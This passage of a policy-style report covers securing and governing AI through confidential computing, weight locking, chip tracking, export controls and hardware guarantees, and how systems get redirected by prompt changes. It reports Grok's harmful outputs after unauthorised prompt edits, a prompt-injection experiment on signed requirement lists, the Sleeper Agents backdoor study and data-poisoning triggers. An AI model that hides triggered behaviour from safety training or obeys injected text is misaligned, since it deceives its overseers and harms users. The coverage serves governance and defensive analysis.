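These problems may help explain why deployment has lagged behind the speed tests. In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), an agenda for the field, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues describe the gap between demonstrations and working services as substantial. They report that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into production. When Anthropic introduced the 2025 design, it said it was "researching and building" this technology.

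### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device sends a readable request only after verifying the server, whereas in the design for protecting weights, a key service verifies the server before releasing a key.

Before sending a request, the device obtains attestations from servers that Apple built with its own chips. It uses only servers running software that Apple has entered in a public log, and it encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers delete the request after answering, and their software doesn't let Apple's staff log in remotely to view it. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and pays rewards for finding serious flaws.

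Apple makes the chips, writes the software, approves it and runs the servers. A user's device rejects any software version that isn't in the log, which makes it hard for Apple to secretly send one person's requests to a special version. But Apple can add a new version to the log without an outsider's agreement, and it also writes the software that checks the log on the user's device. The system is designed to protect users' data, and it doesn't stop Apple from changing or copying its own models.

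Smaller companies sell comparable services. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a product meant to hide prompts and answers even from the company that supplies the machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. According to the post, a court order couldn't make such a provider hand over users' questions, because the provider wouldn't be able to read them. That protects users, but it could also deprive an investigator of the only record of a crime. A provider could run its misuse classifiers inside the protected area, but would then have to decide which results could leave it.

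### Forged attestation reports

The key service relies on the assumption that only a genuine chip can sign a report. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that broke this assumption for recent Intel server processors. They extracted keys that sign attestation reports, and could then produce valid reports for software running outside a protected area. They also extracted secret keys from protected areas on AMD processors. Nvidia's confidential mode relies on a protected main processor, so the researchers could use forged reports to undermine it too.

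The attack required physical access to the inside of a server, administrator-level control of its software and less than $1,000 of equipment. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published another attack that autumn, Battering RAM, which used about $50 of parts against servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security at data centres can reduce the risk. This position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers on the internet, since a remote hacker can't open the server. It is less helpful to a developer who fears the data centre's operator, because the operator has physical access and controls the software. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels require a trusted execution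 environment to protect against physical attacks.

If the key service accepts a report from any genuine chip, one compromised processor anywhere may be enough to obtain the key to the weights. Its owner could send a forged report that names the approved loader and includes the owner's own temporary public key. The owner would also need the encrypted weights file, which a developer may store with less protection because it is encrypted. A developer can reduce the danger by approving individual chips as well as software, and by keeping those chips in buildings it trusts. A break in the signature method, which was the fear behind the warnings of December 2026, would allow attackers to forge reports without access to any server.

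Models on phones and other small devices are more exposed, because the attacker may own the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, notes that isolation makes attacks harder but that researchers have often found ways around it.

### Other ways to lock a model

#### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society for their agenda. The group ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be specialised hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse. It is a proposal for the field to design and build, so there are no test results. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and the agenda discloses that its recommendations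 could increase demand for the company's services.

The idea resembles a hardware security module, but weights are much harder to enclose than a signing key. A hardware security module can keep its key inside because making a signature takes little computation. Running a model requires reading a large part of its weights for every step of an answer. If the module stored the weights but sent them to ordinary GPUs for calculation, the weights would constantly leave the module. It would therefore have to enclose the chips that do the calculation, along with their power and cooling. Such a module could resist physical tampering, which Intel and AMD say their processors aren't designed to do.

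#### Models that work only with a key

A developer can also remove a small but essential part of the weights and use it as a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called AdaLoc, which finds the weights that most affect a model's answers and sets them to zero in the distributed copy. An authorised user restores the missing values. Later updates change only those values, so the developer can send a new key instead of the whole file.

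Wang and colleagues tried this on six networks that classify images or text. On a test with 100 kinds of image, a model without its key was right 1.02% of the time, about the same as guessing. Earlier locking methods left models up to 87% accurate after an update. Wang and colleagues did not test any large generative models, and image classifiers are much smaller and simpler than the large language models a state might steal.

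The method doesn't stop an authorised user from keeping the restored model or passing it on. A thief who has only the locked copy can also try to retrain the missing part. Wang and colleagues assume that the thief has limited data, but a rival developer or a government could have plenty. The method could be useful alongside a trusted execution environment that holds the key, since an attacker would then need to steal both the locked copy and the key.

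#### Rearranging GPU memory

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM scrambles the layout of a model's weights in GPU memory. Software normally stores the weights in large, orderly blocks, so someone who copies the memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory and periodically moves them, while the legitimate program keeps a map of their locations.

In a test on Nvidia L40S chips, Jain and colleagues copied the memory and reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected Llama model in about eight hours. When CloakLM protected the model, they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM caused no measurable slowdown in models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers only simulated a second attack, which intercepts data on its way to the GPU.

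CloakLM is a working prototype that needs no new hardware, but Jain and colleagues claim only that it makes theft harder. The numbers are still readable, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling might find a better way to sort them than the one in the test. They also assume that the server's operating system is trustworthy. Anyone who controls that system can read the map, so CloakLM doesn't protect a developer from an operator who controls it.

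#### Weights built into a chip

A manufacturer can build a model's weights into a chip's circuits, so that they never exist on the chip as a file. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced a chip containing Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and claimed about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Taalas designed the chip for speed and low cost. Anyone could already download that model, so the chip did not test how well such hardware keeps weights secret.

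If the chip has no command for reading out the weights, a remote attacker can't copy them, however long the attacker controls the server. Someone with the chip could try to recover the weights by examining its circuits under a microscope, but this would take specialised equipment and skill. The developer and the chip factory would still have the weights in their design files, so thieves would probably try those first.

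Building weights into a chip makes them about as hard to alter as to copy. The developer can't repair a dangerous fault in the weights without making new chips, and leading developers replace their models within months. Anyone who has the chip can also run the model, unless the chip contains a separate lock that requires permission. The approach therefore suits a small, stable model in a device better than a large hosted service.

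### What can an outsider verify?

Tinfoil, which runs open models in trusted execution environments, gives customers software that makes the check automatically. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, the software compares the chip's report with a public log on every connection to verify that the server is running exactly the code and weights the company has published. If Anthropic offered the same for Claude, the insurer's server could refuse to send the claims handler's question to any machine running an unlisted version. The insurer would then know which version answered, which an ordinary API reply can't prove.

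The insurer learns little from the check unless it knows what the digest stands for. An outsider can find out what the approved program does if they have the source code and a reproducible build. With only the digest, they can tell that the program hasn't changed, but not whether it secretly stores every question. Weights are even harder to assess, because nobody can read billions of numbers and tell how the model will behave. Gekker and colleagues add that there is no common standard for checking reports from different makers' chips, so a customer of several cloud companies may need several sets of tools.

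Attestation covers only the machine that produced the report. It can't show that the developer has no other copy, or that an unapproved version isn't running on another server. It also identifies software, not people. A developer's engineers could run the approved program with harmful instructions, and the report would be unchanged unless the measurement included those instructions.

The report doesn't show whether the software should have been approved either. Suppose a developer approves a version that gives its chief executive's instructions priority over everyone else's. The chip measures that version correctly, the key service finds it on the list and the customer's software accepts it. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice the problem, but only someone with the power to refuse approval can keep the version from running.

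## Can chip suppliers and data-centre operators decide who runs AI?

A cloud company that can't read a protected model can still switch off the server it runs on. Large models need chips, buildings and electricity. Suppliers can refuse to provide these, and governments can order them to refuse. Most power over compute lets its holder keep a model from running but gives little influence over the model's answers.

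### Who can do what

The chip maker, usually Nvidia for large models, chooses its customers. After a sale, it can withhold repairs and updates. It could also release signed firmware that changes how a chip works, but the operator normally decides whether to install it.

The exporting state decides which foreign sales are legal. American law covers many advanced chips made abroad because their makers use American designs or technology.

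The data-centre operator houses the machines and can cut off anyone who uses them, but the customer who rents the machines chooses which model to load. Anthropic is such a customer when it runs Claude in another company's data centre. The insurer in the earlier example is not, because it only sends questions to a model that Anthropic runs.

| Holder | Run | Instruct | Alter | Stop | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
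| Chip maker | Can refuse to sell chips | No | Only through firmware the operator installs | Not on chips already sold | No |
| Exporting state | Can ban sales and some rentals | No | No | Only by ordering a company to do it | No |
| Data-centre operator | Supplies the machines and can refuse | Can change requests it can read | Yes, unless hardware protects the weights | Yes | Yes, unless hardware protects the weights |
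| Customer renting machines | Yes, while the operator allows it | Yes | Yes, if it has the weights | Its own copies | Yes, if it has the weights |

The chip maker and the exporting state have most of their power before a machine is installed, while the operator and the customer have most of theirs when it is running. A government can extend its control by ordering companies under its law to use their powers on its behalf.

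### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft forbids mass surveillance of civilians in its terms, and its review found evidence for parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

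Microsoft could stop the service at once, but it relied on outsiders to learn why it should. It searched its own business records and said it hadn't looked at the customer's content. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had information Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy commitments.

The decision covered particular subscriptions, and Microsoft kept other Israeli government contracts. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. A customer with its own copies and another willing supplier can carry on elsewhere, so an operator's refusal is most effective when other operators refuse too or have no machines to spare.

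### Export rules for rented chips

Until recently, American export controls mainly covered shipments. Companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

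On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply these chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

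The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later starts using its chips for such customers. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. In effect, the American government relies on the operator's knowledge of its customers, which neither BIS nor Nvidia has.

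Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has enough. The rule also punishes honest businesses to some extent, because it requires licences for most chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a server seller with customers in Malaysia who supported extra safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

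The exporting state's government can also be divided over which sales to allow. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported in January that the Trump administration would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. A House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block such licences. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by its latest earnings call. A foreign company's access to American chips therefore depends partly on the outcome of disputes in Washington.

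### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export rules are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips went. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

One proposed remedy is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A secure version could work as follows:

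1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key built into it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records the total time.
4. Landmarks in other places repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere that fits all the results.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

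distance = 300 × t / 2 km.

A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore with a round trip of 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. Hainan, the closest Chinese province, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from a landmark by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer, because the answer can't travel faster than light. A slow answer proves little, since an honest chip may have a poor connection. Light covers only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and cables rarely follow a straight line, so most chips are much closer to the landmark than the formula's limit. A cautious inspector still uses the higher speed of light in a vacuum, because a smuggler might have a faster radio link.

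The random number stops the owner from preparing answers in advance, and the signature stops a different chip near the landmark from answering instead. Both protections fail if someone extracts the chip's key, as researchers did in 2025 with the keys that some processors use to sign attestation reports.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km), citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. By the formula, that accuracy requires a complete answer in about 0.2 milliseconds, so the landmark has to be nearby and the chip has to sign quickly. It is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait, though that matters only if Singapore and Malaysia have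 different rules.

### Licences, connection limits and remote disabling

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Two American reports from 2024 helped start the debate about controls that could: *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues. The RAND report examined expiring licences and limits on chip connections.

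#### Expiring licences

An expiring licence works like a prepaid card. The chip contains a licensing authority's public key and a counter that the chip's owner can't reset. The authority signs a licence that names the chip and allows a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, works until the counter reaches the limit, and then stops or slows down until it receives another licence. Each licence has its own number, so the owner can't reuse an old one.

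The chip doesn't have to be online, because someone can deliver the licence on a memory stick. A thief therefore gains nothing by disconnecting the chip from the network. If each licence lasts about 90 days and the authority refuses to renew the licences of stolen chips, a chip stolen at a random moment will work for about 45 more days on average.

#### Connection limits

A chip maker could also allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips, such as the eight in one server, and make links to any other chip much slower. This would make it harder to train a large model, which usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. It would do less to stop someone from running a finished model that fits within one group. The limit also depends on training methods still needing fast links.

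#### Remote disabling

To disable a chip remotely, an authority sends it a signed command to stop. The command can take effect in seconds, but it has to reach the chip, so a smuggler can avoid it by keeping the chip disconnected. Honest owners who keep their chips online remain subject to it.

The choice between an expiring licence and a stop command also depends partly on which failure would be worse if the authority's signing key were stolen or lost. A thief with the licensing key could keep stolen chips running but couldn't cancel anyone else's licence, whereas a thief with the key for stop commands could stop every chip the commands can reach. But if the authority loses its licensing key, all the chips will eventually stop unless they can accept another key.

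### A guard sealed in with the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. It would seal each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof box with a second processor. This guarantee processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip and could encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it.

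If sensors detected someone trying to open the box, the box would erase its secrets, including the key that signs its statements. It could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues want this protection to be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The guarantee processor could apply any of the controls described above, alone or in combination. It could refuse to run far from a trusted landmark, require a licence for computations above a certain size, or keep a model's weights encrypted except on approved chips. It could also certify that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model.

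Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. It could be the chip's owner, one government or a group of states that all have to sign each change. To keep the chips current, the guarantee processor could require new firmware every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the firmware couldn't set off the fuses from a distance, but could stop every chip within three months by refusing to sign an update. If several states had to agree on each update, any state with a veto could threaten to do the same.

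The design can also work without enforcement, only certifying facts such as a chip's location or how a company trained a model. Other states then decide what to do about those facts. Petrie and colleagues think this would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. A government could still punish an owner for refusing to provide the certificates, but the chip would keep working.

#### Could it support a treaty?

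FlexHEG is mainly meant to let rival states check that the others are keeping an agreement, without handing over secrets. Petrie and colleagues give a simple model of when such an agreement would last. It assumes that other states notice cheating early enough to leave the cheat at most a 75% chance of winning the race. States must also believe that racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe and that winning would be less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

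A rough calculation gives the same limit. Let the agreement be worth 1, and let defeat and catastrophe both be worth 0. At those limits, racing is worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01,

or almost exactly as much as the agreement. If faster detection cut the cheat's chance of winning to 50%, racing would be worth only 0.68. But a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would value racing at 1.11 and might cheat. Better chips can speed up detection, but they can't make governments agree about the danger.

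#### What would have to be built

No FlexHEG device is in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules conceptual and recommends pursuing expiring licences and connection limits in parallel. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and today's protected processors fall well short of that.

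One cheaper option is to adapt existing server parts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers changing firmware, retrofitting hardware and using a server's network card to enforce the controls. Petrie and colleagues suggest that locks, seals and cameras could protect such early systems.

Even a perfect guarantee processor couldn't distinguish every harmful use from a legitimate one. If a model searches software for weaknesses, the chip does the same calculations whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. States that can make their own chips could also leave an agreement by producing some without guarantee processors.

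### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is much more modest. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a congressional committee's description of it as requiring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the vote was 42–0 and that the bill didn't force companies to install location tracking or remote disabling. The commerce secretary could also waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

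The committee's text requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or physical security. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as such a mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled goods before an expected inspection. Random visits would reduce that problem. The text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

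As of early December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Eastland reported that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This would let the government locate chips but not switch them off. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced chip verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

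Companies have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Infobae reports that CSET found in September that signal-delay checks were the cheapest option.

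Nvidia already had software that could do part of the job. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* explains that the software estimates the chips' location from network and system data instead of GPS. An open-source program on each server collects the data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program can only read data, not change the chip's settings.

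On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise companies that ignore it.

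An operator controls the server that the software runs on and could remove the software or feed it false data. Removal would attract attention, but false data is harder to notice on older chips, because TecnoAndroid lists cryptographic attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 belong to the earlier Hopper generation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of these two chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Nvidia plans to continue inspecting customers' sites, which could catch some of what the software misses.

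### The dispute over built-in controls

#### Enforceable rules

Supporters of chip controls argue that paperwork alone is a weak safeguard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to the uranium needed for nuclear weapons and calls for governments to know reliably where the chips are. It describes adding location checks to firmware as a fairly tractable engineering problem, and enforcing export rules as a much harder political one.

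The prosecutions support the claim that shipping documents aren't enough, but they don't show how much smuggling a location check would prevent. If a smuggler never connects a chip to a landmark server, the check will show only that the chip has stopped reporting, not where it is. Investigators would know sooner than they do now which buyer to question, but this may not achieve much if the buyer was a shell company that has since disappeared. An expiring licence would be a stronger deterrent because it would make the chip itself less useful, but it would also introduce the dangers that Nvidia warns about.

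#### A single weakness

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a built-in off-switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could attack. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Reber distinguished such features from optional software that an owner controls, like a service for finding a lost phone. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reported that Nvidia's tracking service did not include such an off-switch.

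Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can disable, but its technical point is sound. If one key could stop chips in hospitals, banks and military systems, every hostile intelligence agency would want it. The stolen Microsoft key showed how much damage one badly managed key can do.

The Clipper chip is weaker evidence than Reber suggests. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users avoid the government's access but did not expose anyone's messages. A chip licence could fail in the same way, and honest users would lose little.

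Nvidia already signs the firmware for its chips, so a thief with that key and a way to install a harmful update might be able to disable them now. Operators can currently test an update first or refuse it, but FlexHEG's three-month deadline would take away that choice. The objection is therefore strongest against stop commands and compulsory updates, and weakest against location reports that the owner can inspect. Designers can reduce the danger by dividing the signing key, though this creates more possible vetoes, or by giving different regions different keys.

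#### Suspicion in China

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for sale in China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials later warned Nvidia against tracking features and stopped local firms from buying its products.

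China also has an interest in promoting its own chip makers, so the accusation isn't good evidence that a backdoor exists. But American politicians were proposing to make exported chips report their location, and some wanted to go further. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry about a future update even if the present chip had no backdoor. So could buyers in friendly countries, who have seen American rules change several times in two years.

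Publishing the design would partly help, since buyers could check what a mechanism does. Petrie and colleagues also propose that rival states inspect the factories and take sample chips apart. Neither step would reassure a buyer about a mechanism that openly gives a foreign government the final decision. That buyer would need a share in the decision, or a guarantee that certain uses can never be blocked. Either would reduce Washington's control, which may make the arrangement less attractive to the people now asking for it.

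### Large deployments, small models and chips already sold

Control over compute is strongest when someone needs many chips at once. A service for millions of people takes thousands of GPUs, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. The world's GPUs are also concentrated in few places. A 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited by Gomes, found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance.

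A single copy of a large model needs much less. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough to hold the one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model from the earlier example. The November rule allows 750 chips, which would fill about 93 such servers, so a Chinese company could rent enough computing to run dozens of copies of a model that size without crossing the threshold. The rule is better at preventing large training projects and mass-market services than at stopping a government agency from running a model it already has.

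Chip suppliers and data-centre operators have almost no control over who runs small models. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop. Gomes points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that let people do this without a cloud provider. As models become more efficient, people can also do more with chips that nobody monitors. According to a Stanford report that Gomes cites, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

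Gomes argues that restrictions may push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored models, where authorities have even less oversight. Smuggling followed export controls, and people downloaded many more open models in those years. But open models are also free, private and easy to adapt, so many people would have chosen them anyway. Gomes's evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions make matters worse.

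Chips already sold are difficult to control because they have no licence counter or sealed guard, and their owners have little reason to install software that could report them. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it may never cover a chip that stays where it is. This gap should shrink as owners replace old chips with faster ones that contain the new controls, though more slowly if buyers turn to Chinese chips, which American law can't require to include those controls.

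## Can a system be redirected while all three controls hold?

A model's answers can change unexpectedly even when its developer keeps the weights secret, knows where all its chips are and locks its signing keys in hardware. The weights determine how a model responds to a given input, but other software controls what goes into that input, which model receives it and what happens to the answer. Some employees need to be able to change that software to do their jobs.

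### Prompts, routing, filters, tools and further training

The easiest thing to change is the system prompt, which is text that an operator puts before every conversation. The insurer in the earlier example writes one for its claims application. If an administrator there added a line telling Claude to favour low settlements, every claims handler would get different advice, even though the weights and machines had not changed.

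Routing software can send a question to a different model, and filters can start blocking answers they used to allow, or the reverse. Connected tools bring in text that nobody at the company wrote. Willison (2025) quotes an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When people asked its chatbot Grok 4 for its surname, the chatbot searched the web and picked up a viral joke about it calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI adjusted the prompts in response.

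Further training alters the weights, but the team doing it has permission to change them, and the release manager signs the new version like any other.

Many of these changes are harmless, and developers often need to make them quickly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions Drew Breunig's review of Claude's 17,000-word system prompt, in which he found many "hotfixes" for problems discovered after release. One was a statement that Donald Trump was president, added because Claude's training data ended before he took office. Platformer objects that companies constantly make such changes without telling users.

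### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, television and a photograph from a dog show. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Computer scientist Jen Golbeck tried it herself and got such similar replies that she concluded they were hard-coded. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

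xAI gave its explanation late the next day. Its statement, which IT-Online quotes, blamed an "unauthorised modification" to Grok's prompt on X. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said this violated its internal policies and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. Newsday (2025) reported that the company attributed the change to an employee. xAI named nobody, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it didn't disclose what had happened to the staff involved. These details come from xAI's own investigation. Outsiders could check the replies but not who had edited the prompt.

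The company had already had a warning in February, when users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction not to name Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

After the May incident, xAI promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.
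- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

### Would a signature requirement have helped?

If xAI's servers had refused any system prompt that two reviewers hadn't signed, the person who edited the prompt at 3:15 a.m. would have needed a second person's key. If that person had skipped the review, Grok would have kept running on the old prompt. A signature requirement could therefore have replaced the promised checks on unreviewed changes, provided that the same employee couldn't edit the software that verified the signatures.

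Signing the prompt would not have replaced the review, because a valid signature doesn't show that the signer read the text or understood its effects. It also would not have replaced publication or monitoring, because a company can sign a prompt and keep it secret, and a properly approved prompt can still produce terrible answers.

Grok's next failure, in July 2025, shows why monitoring matters. It posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the problem to an update of "an upstream code path" on 7 July and removed the outdated code. The instructions xAI blamed included one to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid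 of offending people who are politically correct. A reviewer could easily have approved that instruction without expecting Grok to praise Hitler.

The July failure also exposed a gap in xAI's promise to publish its prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this instruction didn't appear in xAI's published prompt history. The company updated that history by hand, and Willison recommended automating it. A stricter system would let servers load prompts only from the public log, as Apple's devices accept only servers running logged software. It would have to check the complete text just before the model receives it, because other code could add a sentence to the stored prompt after an earlier check.

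Even a complete log of prompts would leave some changes unexplained. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder speculated that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its answers. Nobody outside the company could rule that out by reading the prompt.

Signing also does not protect against tampering that happens before the text is signed. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested systems in which one AI model turns a task into a list of requirements, software signs the list, and other models carry it out. The experimenters inserted a misleading line before signing. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the line corrupted every list and raised unsafe outcomes from 11.1% to 63.9%, even though every signature was valid. The paper recommends taking requirements only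 from an authenticated source, or having someone confirm the list before it is signed.

### Behaviour hidden during training

A person who can influence a model's training can redirect the model before the developer signs its weights. The usual method is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. If the developer doesn't notice the backdoor, it signs the finished weights, and the server then passes both the signature check and attestation.

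The best-known demonstration is the "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024, then tested whether standard safety training would remove this backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive this training. In some cases, training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer than it was.

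Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied an attacker who can only slip documents into the training data, for example by publishing them on the web. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

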